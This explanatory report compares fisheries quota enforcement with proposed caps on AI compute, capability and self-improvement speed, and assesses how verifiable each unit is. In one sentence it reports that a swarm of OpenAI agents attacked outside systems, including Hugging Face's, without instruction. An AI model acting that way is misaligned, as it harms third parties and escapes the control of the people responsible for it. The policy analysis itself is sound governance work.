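# What fisheries quota enforcement implies for verifying caps on AI development

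## How fishing quotas work and what caps on AI are being proposed

A fishing quota limits the weight of fish that a country, company or vessel may take from one population in one season. Governments adopted quotas widely from the 1970s onward, after larger ships and better sonar allowed fleets to empty fishing grounds that earlier fleets could only partly deplete. Regulators have since had to enforce these limits on competing operators who work far out at sea, report most of their own catch and often dispute the science used to set them.

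In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies, and more than a thousand employees of such companies, began to ask for ways to limit how fast AI advances. These limits would also bind rivals, and most of the activity would happen inside private data centres, so lessons from fisheries may help in enforcing them. The comparison is this report's own inference from separate research on fisheries and AI, and readers may dispute it.

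### A year in a quota fishery

Regulators manage fish by stock. A stock is a population of one species in one area that breeds mostly within itself, such as North Sea cod. The example below uses invented round numbers to show how the yearly cycle works.

A fishing quota starts with a stock assessment, a statistical estimate of how many fish there are and how many the fleet can safely take. Because nobody can count the fish directly, scientists fit a population model to the catches that vessels reported in past years, the ages of fish sampled in port, and the hauls of research ships that trawl the same way every year. The model might estimate 400,000 tonnes of adult fish, with a plausible range of 300,000 to 520,000.

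Scientists then turn the estimate into advice, often using a formula agreed beforehand that gives the fraction of the stock the fleet may take at each stock size. If the formula allows a quarter, the advice is 100,000 tonnes. In the north-east Atlantic, the advice comes from the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, an intergovernmental science body.

Ministers or a management council then make a political decision on the total allowable catch (TAC), the weight of fish from one stock that all vessels together may take in a season. European Union fisheries ministers set many of the EU's TACs each December and may exceed the scientific advice. American law forbids the regional councils to exceed the catch level that their own scientific committees recommend. Suppose the ministers in this example set the TAC at 110,000 tonnes.

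Officials divide the total allowable catch into quotas. If the total is 110,000 tonnes, a country with a 30% share receives 33,000 tonnes, which it splits among its companies or vessels. A boat with 1% of the national quota may then land 330 tonnes. Each skipper records the catch in a logbook, and the buyer files a separate record of what was sold. Officials add up the landings and close the fishery when the sum nears the limit.

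Throughout the season, officials compare logbooks with sales records, inspectors board vessels, and some boats carry cameras or an observer (an independent person who records what the crew catches and throws back). A skipper who breaks the rules may face a fine, lose the catch or the licence, or start the next year with a smaller quota. The season's reports go into the next assessment, so a false logbook that hides an overrun this year also distorts the estimate used to set next year's limit.

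The cycle is slow. An assessment finished in mid-2026 typically uses catch data up to the end of 2025 and supports a TAC for 2027. Data that old is usually good enough for a species that lives fifteen or twenty years.

### Why a fleet needs a limit

Each fisher keeps all the gain from their own catch, while all fishers share the loss from depleting the stock. The economist H. Scott Gordon described this problem in 1954, and the biologist Garrett Hardin later made it famous as the tragedy of the commons.

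An extra tonne of fish might earn one skipper in a fleet of 100 boats $2,000 after fuel and wages, but cut the fleet's future catches by $5,000 because those fish would otherwise have grown and bred. The skipper bears a hundredth of that loss, or $50, and comes out $1,950 ahead, while the fleet as a whole is $3,000 worse off. In general, if p is the profit on the extra tonne, d the damage to future catches and n the number of boats, the skipper gains whenever p is greater than d/n, and the fleet loses whenever p is less than d. When p is between d/n and d, the skipper profits from a catch that leaves the fleet worse off, and this range widens as the number of boats grows.

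If one boat holds back, it hardly helps, because another boat takes the fish. A skipper who would accept a limit for everyone still has no reason to keep to it alone, or while suspecting that the others cheat. Enforcement is therefore central to quotas, because without it nobody has a reason to comply.

The damage from overfishing compounds because a depleted stock adds less each year. In the simplest textbook model, a stock of size B grows each year by rB(1 − B/K), where K is the size at which it would level off with no fishing and r is its growth rate when food and space are plentiful. Growth peaks at half of K. With K at 800,000 tonnes and r at 0.5, a stock of 400,000 tonnes adds 100,000 a year, and the fleet can take that amount indefinitely. If the stock falls to 200,000 tonnes, it adds only 75,000, so the same catch shrinks it by 25,000 in the first year. The remaining 175,000 tonnes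 add only about 68,000, so the stock loses about 32,000 in the second year, and the losses keep growing as long as the fleet takes 100,000 a year. If the fleet cuts its catch below the yearly growth, the stock recovers and the boats can eventually take more than before.

### How well quotas have worked

The United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) reviews the world's fisheries every two years. Its 2026 review classed 62.4% of stocks as biologically sustainable, down from 64.5% two years earlier (Wyke, 2026, *Five takeaways from the FAO's SOFIA Report 2026*). Fleets are overfishing the other 37.6% or have done so in the past. The environmental news site Mongabay (2026) called the 62.4% figure a new low and noted that the review covers around 70% of global fisheries. Part of the fall comes from changes in FAO's methods and its list of stocks, so the real decline is a little smaller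 than it looks. FAO's *SOFIA 2026* announcement put wild capture at about 92 million tonnes in 2024, still within the range of 86 to 94 million tonnes that has held since the late 1980s.

The share of stocks that are sustainable varies widely by region and species. All 15 monitored stocks in the Antarctic areas are sustainable, compared with 58 of 127 in the Mediterranean and Black Sea. Just over 91% of assessed tuna stocks are sustainable, even though tuna cross national boundaries and countries have to manage them jointly. Measured by weight landed instead of number of stocks, the sustainable share is 72.6%, which suggests that the big, valuable stocks are better managed.

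American figures are consistent with this. In October, the US fisheries agency, NOAA Fisheries (2026), published its latest yearly report on the status of stocks. *Number of stocks on NOAA's overfishing list drops to an all-time low* (Cooke, 2026) reported that the list fell from 23 to 15, out of the 522 stocks or groups of stocks that the agency tracks. The list is based on the rate of fishing, so a stock can leave it and still be small, because numbers take years to rebuild after fishing eases.

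Wyke was writing for the Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies sustainable fisheries and has an interest in showing that management works. The pattern is also a correlation: governments spend their management budgets on rich, productive stocks, which may be easier to keep healthy anyway. Still, the regions with fewer sustainable stocks do tend to combine heavier fishing with weaker management, and few fisheries scientists doubt that weaker management contributes to heavier fishing. Wyke also quotes an FAO official who says that management costs weigh proportionally more on small fisheries with low returns. In this respect frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, looks more like tuna fishing than a village fishery, because a few very rich companies build it and the cost of monitoring them would be small relative to their revenue.

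### The calls for pacing in 2026

The proposals for AI came in quick succession. Most concern pacing, which means slowing improvement in AI capabilities without stopping development. The main worry behind them is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same.

In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that critics were unpersuaded. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the call was genuine and said there was no chance of a slowdown, remarking that Elon Musk "would never slow down".

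On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter titled Pacing the Frontier. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the software developer Simon Willison later put the number at 1,324. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the frontier (quoted in Fortune, 2026), and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, pointed out that the request was limited to having mechanisms ready for later use and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

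Two days later, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) summarized the companies' position that a slowdown may soon be necessary but no company can risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Gordon's fishery is the same problem with more players.

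Amodei went further on the weekend of 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for a change of mind. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems, among them those of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, without any instruction to do so; he feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed three steps:

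1. Companies admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, China above all.

Rivals agreed within days. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the embedded evaluators a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would follow suit. Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer of the Grok models, also agreed that development should slow, although Giansiracusa had named him as the obstacle. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) weighed this agreement against competition with China, the profit motive and pushback from President Trump. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political scientist Dave Karpf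 accepted that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but he objected to the proposal coming from Amodei, whose company was winning that race, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all.

Amodei (2026) published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November. It outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators (which a White House accord had also endorsed), a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still considered a full stop infeasible and undesirable. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of building it, by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the start moved from November to January, and that the company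 will delay it further if it is not satisfied with its security by then.

A six-week delay is a real sacrifice for a company in a close race, and it counts for more than a favourable post on social media. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and will judge when it should end. A skipper who chooses to stay in port for a fortnight shows some good faith, but this does not show that a quota would hold. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects more fundamentally to Amodei's strategy of leading the field and drawing others towards better safety practice. It argues that a leader also draws others into going faster, which is not worth it if the leader's own safety practice is inadequate.

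### Limits on compute, capability and speed

Calls to slow down don't specify exactly what a regulator would limit. The fullest list of options is in *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and policy proposals about advanced AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) drew up the list in about a week after the July letter and labelled it tentative.

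A compute cap limits the computing work that a developer may use for a stated purpose, such as improving its models. Lifland and colleagues would set one indirectly, through minimums. A company would have to use, for example, at least 70% of its compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose code and results it publishes. That leaves at most 5% for unpublished work on stronger models. Outside auditors would check the split. One proposed format is verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD), a regular report that an auditor confirms. Under the publication rule, auditors need not decide whether a given experiment is really about safety, because a company has little wish to publish its best ideas for making models stronger.

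Some compute thresholds in AI policy trigger requirements rather than cap training. Quartz (2026) reports that the framework Anthropic presented to Congress in June would require safety tests for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, if the developer also exceeds a threshold for revenue or research spending. A company could exceed the compute threshold by any amount, provided it submitted to the tests and the government did not block the release.

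A capability cap limits how capable a developer's models may become, or how fast they may improve. The broadest version on the list is a temporary ban on any improvement in frontier models, including those that a company uses only internally. A narrower version would let companies build stronger models but restrict which ones they may use for AI research. Under the proposal, the government would also track capability through a combined test score, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and tighten or loosen the compute minimums according to how quickly the score rose.

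A speed limit on self-improvement slows the feedback loop in which AI models help build their successors, usually by imposing a waiting period. Anthropic has adopted an experimental wait of 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Older models can keep helping during the wait, but each gain takes longer to feed into the next because the newest and strongest model contributes later. Lifland and colleagues class their rule as a cap on capability, and the categories do overlap, but an inspector would need different evidence for it, namely the date training ended and a record of which model did what.

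Lifland and colleagues call all three imperfect proxies for risk, which they would ultimately prefer to limit directly. Independent assessors would certify that a company stays below, for example, a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. They concede that such a regime needs more preparation and leaves more room for government incompetence or bad intent.

### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

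Each part of a quota system has a rough counterpart in these proposals.

| Part of the system | In a fishery | For AI |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of what is safe | Stock assessment | Capability tests and risk assessments |
| Overall limit | Total allowable catch | Cap on compute, capability or speed |
| Individual share | Quota | Each developer's allowance |
| Watcher on the spot | Observer or camera aboard | Embedded evaluator |
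| Self-report | Logbook | Report on how a company divides its compute |
| Remote tracking | Position device on the vessel | Tracking of AI chips |
| Penalty | Fine, lost licence, smaller quota next year | None yet, as no such cap is in force |

The incentive is similar too. A developer that moves faster keeps the customers and the revenue, while the added danger falls on everybody. But whereas fishers share a stock that regrows, developers share the risk and the limited time for safety work before models reach a dangerous level. When one company speeds up and its rivals follow, all of them have less time for that work. Central to Amodei's case is the claim that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong.

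This weakens the motive to comply. Fishers who hold back can expect larger catches later, and they can watch the stock recover. An AI developer that holds back gets a lower probability of disaster, which doesn't appear in its accounts, and only if the other developers hold back too. Amodei compares caps on AI to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. That is arguably a better comparison for motive, since the benefit of those treaties was also avoiding catastrophe. Fisheries are more useful for understanding the daily work of enforcing limits on many commercial operators.

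Fish catches are easier to measure than AI capability. Any accurate scale gives the same weight for a catch of cod, and most disputes are about fish that were never weighed. Capability has no comparable unit, so evaluators infer it from tests. A developer can train a model towards those tests, which is why Lifland and colleagues want some of the tests in their index to stay private. Two competent evaluators may also disagree about the result.

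A depleted stock can also often recover, though it may take decades. Canada closed the northern cod fishery off Newfoundland in 1992 and did not lift the moratorium until 2024. A regulator who sets a TAC too high can usually correct it later, and can take an overrun out of next year's quota. But once someone has copied a dangerous AI model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or worked out how to build another like it, no later cut in the cap can undo that. Anthropic gave protecting its weights as a main reason for the six-week delay. An AI cap therefore has to prevent the kind of breach that a fisheries regulator could discover and correct afterwards.

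AI also changes within months, whereas the biology of cod does not change between one assessment and the next. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". According to The Straits Times, the evaluation group METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If AI caps followed the fisheries timetable, a limit for 2027 would be based on measurements from 2025, before any of the models that prompted these proposals existed.

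## What the cap counts: effort, catch, compute or capability

The unit chosen for a cap largely determines how people will get round it. Fisheries regulators have tried input controls, which limit what goes into fishing, such as the number of boats, their engine power or their days at sea, and output controls, which limit the catch, usually in tonnes. The quotas described so far are output controls, but many governments have limited days at sea as well or instead, partly because days are easy to check. An official needs to know only when a boat left port and when it returned.

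In AI, a compute cap is an input control and a capability cap is an output control.

### How better gear weakens a limit on fishing days

Fisheries scientists relate catch to effort with the equation C = qED. C is the catch, E is the effort (say, 100 days of fishing) and D is the density of fish on the grounds. Catchability, q, is the share of the stock that one unit of effort removes. A regulator who limits days controls only E, and skippers can still raise q.

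*Effort creep in longline and purse seine CPUE* (Hoyle, 2024) gives examples of equipment that raised fishing power in ways that counting days would not have detected. During the 1950s, better radio communication roughly doubled the fishing power of Japanese purse seiners, which close a large net around a whole school of fish. On Australian prawn trawlers, a satellite navigation receiver raised fishing power by 4%. Boats that also had a plotter, which draws the boat's track on a chart, gained 7% in the first year and 12% by the third, as skippers learned to use it.

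Researchers call this growth technological creep. According to the University of British Columbia, its scientists Deng Palomares and Daniel Pauly analysed more than 50 studies and found an average increase of 2% a year. *Technological development in fisheries management* puts the average at 3.2%, and *A database of mapped global fishing activity 1950–2017* gives 1.4% for industrial fleets and 5% for small-scale ones. Longer studies tend to give lower estimates. The curve Palomares and Pauly fitted implies about 4% a year for a ten-year study and 1.3% for a hundred-year one. They suspect that scientists tend to measure creep just after an important new device arrives. Hoyle thinks the estimates from long studies are probably too low, because they leave out accumulated knowledge and equipment added to existing boats.

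If fishing power grows by 2% a year, 1,000 days of fishing in 2061 will be equivalent to 2,000 days in 2026. In general, if fishing power grows by a fraction g each year, a fixed limit on days loses half its effect in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which is 35 years at 2%, 22 years at 3.2% and 14 years at 5%. A regulator could offset the creep with a modest cut of 2% or 3% a year in the permitted days, but the university's researchers say that managers usually ignore it.

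Regulators can also choose a tighter unit of effort. Counting sets of the net instead of days stops skippers from gaining by setting the net more often each day, but they can still gain by using a bigger net. *Impact of technological creep on fishing effort and fishing mortality*, which drew on interviews about French, Danish and Basque fleets, suggests that features regulators don't usually measure, such as the length of net used per day or crew size, may affect catch rates substantially. Regulators can write rules for each of these, but skippers then have more reason to improve whatever the rules still leave out.

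The drastic alternative is to forbid better gear. Hoyle cites a study of the Dutch herring fisheries, where the law prevented almost all technical change for more than 300 years.

### Better algorithms as better gear

AI researchers use a quantity much like qE called effective compute, which is the compute a developer uses multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. If a new algorithm or cleaner training data lets a developer reach the same capability with half the operations, the same chips and electricity give it twice the effective compute. A compute cap limits operations but not efficiency, so effective compute can still grow under it.

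That efficiency grows far faster than fishing power. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho reviews the published estimates and gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% chance of it being between 2× and 50×. He adds that his guess could easily change. At 10× a year, a fixed compute cap loses half its effect in about three and a half months. At 2× this takes a year, and at 50× about two months. Earlier analyses often assumed 3× a year, which gives just under eight months.

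Other estimates are scattered around his. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found about 6× a year, with results from 1× to 50× depending on the family of models used for calibration. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an earlier study that found roughly 2–6×. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds that the compute needed for a given level of capability halves every two months. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, advocates halting the development of superintelligence.) The estimates are poor because developers often keep their training compute secret, and because models soon score near 100% on any one test, which then can't measure further progress. They also miss most gains from post-training, the later stages in which developers refine a model. Still, even the slow end of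 Ho's range is about 35 times as fast as 2% creep in a fishery.

The comparison with fishing gear exaggerates the problem in one respect, because sonar works equally well on a small boat or a large one, but some AI methods help mainly at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured efficiency gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from older networks called LSTMs to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations, but 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Developers gained much of the transformer's advantage by making their training runs larger, so a cap that stopped runs from growing would also prevent some of the efficiency gains. How much is unclear, because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations and the researchers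 extrapolated to 10²³.

A compute cap would also affect leaders and followers differently. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that progress at the frontier came mainly from compute, which grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 over the period studied. Shared algorithmic improvements contributed only a factor of 7.5, much less than the yearly rates above would suggest. Below the frontier, the compute needed to reach a modest level of capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000. If that is right, a compute cap would slow the strongest developers considerably, but it would not keep any particular capability out of smaller developers' reach for long. Developers also differ by a factor of up to 61 in the compute they need for the same result, so a single limit would permit models of quite different capability.

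Ho and colleagues provide a rough estimate of how much a freeze on training compute would slow AI progress. On a scale that combines 38 tests, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year. With training compute held fixed, they expect better algorithms alone to add about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. A freeze would therefore cut the pace by a little under half, though their range allows for a cut of anywhere from a tenth to four-fifths. That would be useful if the purpose is to slow progress, but it would not stop models from reaching a dangerous level.

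A compute cap might not prevent runaway self-improvement either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research as a collection of tasks, with fixed numbers of chips and human researchers. Progress lets AI do more of the tasks and lets the same chips do more work on tasks already automated. Research keeps accelerating only if both effects are strong enough. The second is strong enough if doubling the total research effort so far more than doubles the automated labour that the chips supply. Tadepalli estimates 1.07 doublings, barely above the threshold of 1, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Even with compute fixed, progress accelerates without limit in 49% of the simulations. The model leaves out the compute that developers need for training and experiments, so a cap that also covered those would probably restrain developers more than this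 figure implies.

### Landed fish and released models

Output controls such as quotas limit the tonnes of fish caught, so better gear doesn't weaken them. But most quota systems counted fish only when a boat landed them, because officials and buyers were already at the quay, and this gave crews a reason to throw fish back. A skipper whose quota is nearly full can discard small, cheap fish and save the remaining tonnes for large ones, a practice known as high-grading. In a mixed fishery, a boat with haddock quota left but none for cod may net both and discard the cod. If a boat with a 330-tonne quota catches 400 tonnes and discards 70, its landing records show full compliance. Many discarded fish die, so the stock may have lost nearly all 400 tonnes.

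The European Union tried to fix this by changing what it counted. Its old rules forbade crews to land fish for which they had no quota, so they often had to throw it back. CINEA's *Study supporting the evaluation of the landing obligation* (2025) describes how the new rule instead requires crews to keep certain catches, record them and count them against quotas. The obligation took effect in stages from 2015 and has applied fully since 1 January 2019, according to the study.

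The European Commission's evaluation of EU fisheries policy found that the rule had not improved fishing practices or gear selectivity as much as expected, mainly because it was poorly implemented, according to Agence Europe's *Progress towards sustainable fisheries is slow, regrets European Commission*. Crews still discard unwanted fish, according to The Brussels Times' *EU fisheries policy falls short as fish stock recovery lags*, which covers the same evaluation. The wider policy did better, with the share of stocks fished at sustainable levels rising from 50% in 2014 to 63% in 2022.

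The landing obligation changed the legal unit from fish landed to fish caught, but much of the checking still took place in port. It also made honest reporting more expensive, because unwanted fish now fill the hold and use up quota while earning little. It is hard to tell how many crews comply, because those that break the rule throw the evidence overboard. DG MARE (2025), the Commission's fisheries department, planned to assess how well countries had implemented the rule through desk research, case studies and an online survey. These methods can reveal a good deal about laws and attitudes, but they cannot measure what a particular crew discarded at sea. Poor implementation was therefore a predictable result of choosing a unit that few people could observe.

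Public release is the most convenient point for an AI regulator to count a model, because it has a date and allows outsiders to run their own tests. Some existing proposals start there. Amodei, for example, writes that Anthropic has long supported risk assessment requirements for commercially released models. But a rule that applies only on release misses models that a company uses internally. Those models matter most for recursive self-improvement, because a model can help build its successor without ever being released.

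Withholding a model is in one way a worse problem than discarding fish, because a discarded fish is worth nothing to the skipper, while a withheld model may be the most valuable thing the company owns. If a cap applied only to released models, a developer could sell a weaker model and keep the strongest for its own research. The public would see slower progress while the most capable models kept improving as fast as before.

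A capability cap that includes internal models still has a timing problem. A developer learns what a model can do only after training at least part of it, just as a skipper learns what is in the net only after hauling it up. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds considerable variation even among models from the same developer, partly because training has uncertain results. A company that aims just below the cap may therefore exceed it by accident.

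*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that deleting a dangerous model would not settle the matter, because other countries could not verify that every copy was gone. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it. Barnett concludes that a regime should prevent the training of dangerous models, since controlling their use afterwards would mean monitoring far more hardware. This is a reason to set a capability cap well below the level that regulators fear.

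### Four units for an AI cap

The proposals for AI use four main units, and each requires different evidence.

| Unit | Proposed limit | What an inspector must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No training run above 10²⁴ operations | Where the chips are and how many operations each run used |
| Share of compute | At most 5% for unpublished work on stronger models | What the company used its compute for |
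| Capability index | A score that triggers tighter or looser limits | How well internal and released models perform |
| Waiting period | 14 days, 60 to 90 days or about nine months | When training ended and which models did the research |

The figure for training compute comes from a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which is meant to halt progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary. The treaty would ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, and further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would require approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would require neither. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored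 facility. These limits are tight. Among openly available models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the 10²⁴ maximum to train, and gpt-oss-120B about five times.

Compute is the easiest of the four units to measure, because large training runs need thousands of expensive chips, which leave traces in sales records and power consumption. There are still disputes about what to include, as there are when regulators count fishing effort in days or sets of the net. Epoch AI suggests that much of the recent gain in efficiency comes from better data, some of it generated by other models. A count of the operations in the final training run leaves out the compute used to generate that data.

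The greater difficulty is that the limits have to keep falling. Scher and colleagues assume that efficiency improves 3× a year, so the largest cluster that may safely go unmonitored shrinks by the same factor each year. A limit of 16 chips would fall below a single H100 within three years, or in about 14 months at Ho's 10× a year. The regulator would then need to monitor ordinary consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable.

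Scher and colleagues therefore propose to restrict research that makes training more efficient, much as Dutch law held back changes in herring fishing. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But this research would be harder to police than Dutch boats and nets, which anyone in the harbour could see, because a better algorithm may begin as one person's idea. Barnett, who also worked on the treaty, expects restrictions on human researchers to be far less effective once AI systems can do the research themselves. Without restrictions on this research, a fixed compute threshold is at best a temporary measure.

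The treaty allows much faster changes than the yearly cycle for a TAC. The head of its technical body could alter a threshold immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

A limit on the share of compute has a different flaw, which is that the amount allowed grows with the total. The *International AI Safety Report* says that the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If a company's whole stock of compute grew that fast, 5% of next year's total would equal 25% of this year's, before counting any improvement in algorithms. An advantage over a limit on training runs is that the share also covers the compute a company uses to run AI models as researchers, which is the compute that matters for self-improvement in Tadepalli's model. But an auditor must determine the purpose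 of the work as well as its quantity, and the publication rule that Lifland and colleagues propose removes only part of that difficulty.

A capability index comes closest to measuring what people are worried about. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses Ho and colleagues' method, which assumes that a model's score on a test is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. The method estimates C, D and α together from 1,324 results for 179 models, so it can compare two models with no tests in common.

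Better algorithms don't weaken a cap based on a capability index, because they show up in the score. But the index has a larger error than a harbour scale. In simulations with steady progress, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. A single score can also hide a dangerous specialty. Claude models, for example, did better than the index predicted on a coding test and worse on one involving images. The index seems good enough to show that a limit needs review, but too crude to prove that a particular company broke the law.

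The waiting period resembles a closed season, when nobody may fish. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days. For legislation, Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, with an agency free to extend the period substantially. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the voluntary offer almost absurd. He calculates that if six more generations of Claude would bring AI beyond human control, and all progress stopped during each wait, six waits of 14 days would gain the world 84 days. He thinks six generations may well be an overestimate. He also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer period unless its competitors do the same.

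His arithmetic is hard to dispute, and his assumption that nothing progresses during the wait favors Anthropic, since older models and human researchers would keep working. But his argument concerns only the length of the wait, not the choice of unit. On the same assumptions, a wait of 90 days would gain about a year and a half, and the nine months that Lifland and colleagues suggest would gain four and a half years.

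Unlike a compute cap, which loses force as AI research becomes more efficient, a waiting period between model generations has more effect as development speeds up. If each generation takes 120 days to build, a 90-day wait extends the cycle to 210 days, making it 75% longer. If AI then cuts the build time to 30 days, the same wait extends the cycle to 120 days, making it four times as long. A 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year, however good the algorithms are, but a 14-day wait allows up to 26, which is too many to limit progress much.

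A developer could still make each generation a bigger improvement on the last. The law would also have to define when training ends and which models are capable enough to count, and the second definition brings back the need to measure capability. Records of which model did the research are also harder to check from outside than a chip's location.

Compute and time are therefore the better units for the legal limit, and capability is the better guide to where to set it. Lifland and colleagues combine them by using an index to adjust the compute shares. A regulator could also schedule the compute threshold to fall, like a yearly cut in fishing days, but could not rely on a formula alone. If efficiency improves by anything between 2× and 50× a year, the right threshold after one year is between a half and a fiftieth of the original. Capability tests would have to narrow that range several times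 a year, and a 90-day wait would give evaluators time to run them before a new model began work on its successor.

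## Setting the limit under scientific uncertainty

A regulator who relies on capability tests to set a cap needs to know how wrong those tests can be. Fisheries regulators have the same problem with stock assessments. The best-known failure is northern cod, a stock off Newfoundland and southern Labrador that once supported the largest cod fishery in the world. Assessors overestimated the stock for years while the fleet fished it to collapse.

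### How assessors lost track of northern cod

Canada took charge of the cod stock in 1977, when it extended its fishing limits to 200 miles. Assessors tracked the stock using the commercial catch rate (how much trawlers caught per unit of effort) and the catch from a yearly survey by research ships. Hutchings, Walters and Haedrich recount in *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?* that by 1986 the commercial catch rate had risen since 1983 while the survey catch had declined. The assessors assumed that the true trend lay somewhere between the two.

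The catch rate was misleading because of where the boats fished. By the equation C = qED, the catch per unit of effort is qD, which depends on the density of fish where the boats are working, and skippers work where fish are densest. In the research tows reported in *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod*, the share that caught less than 100 kg rose from 76% to 97% between 1981 and 1992, and the share that caught 100 to 500 kg fell from 22% to 2%. But the share that caught more than 500 kg held at about 1.5% until 1992. A few dense patches of cod persisted while the water around them emptied, so trawlers that found the patches kept filling their nets.

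Fisheries scientists call this hyperstability. A common model makes the catch rate proportional to B^β, where B is the size of the stock. If β is 1, the catch rate halves when the stock halves. If β were 0.3, an illustrative value, the stock would have to lose 90% of its fish before the catch rate halved. Better gear hides still more of the decline because it raises the catchability coefficient, q.

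In November 1986 George Winters, who headed a division in the fisheries department's Newfoundland office, presented a paper arguing that assessors had overestimated the stock since 1977 by relying too heavily on trawler catch rates. A scientist later testified to Canada's House of Commons that the director of the laboratory had suppressed this analysis because it was unwanted. A review by researchers at Memorial University of Newfoundland, sponsored by inshore fishers, reached a similar conclusion, but the department dismissed it as superficial. Yet the department's own advisory committee found much the same thing that year. By its revised estimates, meeting its target would have required catches 30% to 70% lower than it had advised.

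Then the autumn survey of 1986 produced an extraordinarily high estimate, which brought the survey back into agreement with the trawlers. Hutchings and colleagues say the stock could not have grown so much in one year, but the assessors included the figure in their 1987 assessment.

In 1990 the committee calculated that a total allowable catch of 100,000 tonnes would meet the conservation target for 1991. It also advised that the target did not need to be reached that year, so the officials and industry representatives who met next never considered that figure. The minister set the limit at 190,000 tonnes. *Unnatural Disaster* (Brubaker, 2000) records that on 2 July 1992 the fisheries minister reversed his department's policy and banned fishing for northern cod. By then the weight of spawning cod had fallen nearly 100-fold.

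The government expected the ban to last two years, but it lasted 32. The government had forecast that the spawning stock would grow more than sixfold by 1994. That implied growth of 126% to 200% a year, while published research on northern cod pointed to 9% to 19%. The forecast's "high" and "low" lines were the central results of two different methods, and neither result had a margin of error, though the two lines together looked like one.

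Researchers dispute how much of this to blame on trawler catch rates. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse of northern cod?* warns that not every supposed lesson of the collapse has been checked against the data, and re-estimates the historical stock to test this one. Scientists have also argued over whether colder water contributed. But the assessors had a second index that contradicted the catch rates, and they had no rule for resolving the disagreement.

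Walters and Maguire (1996), in *Lessons for stock assessment from the northern cod collapse*, add that optimistic forecasts do damage before anyone sets a total allowable catch, because they encourage companies to build too many boats. The owners then need large catches to pay for the boats. AI companies that order data centres expecting a loose cap would have a similar reason to resist a tighter one.

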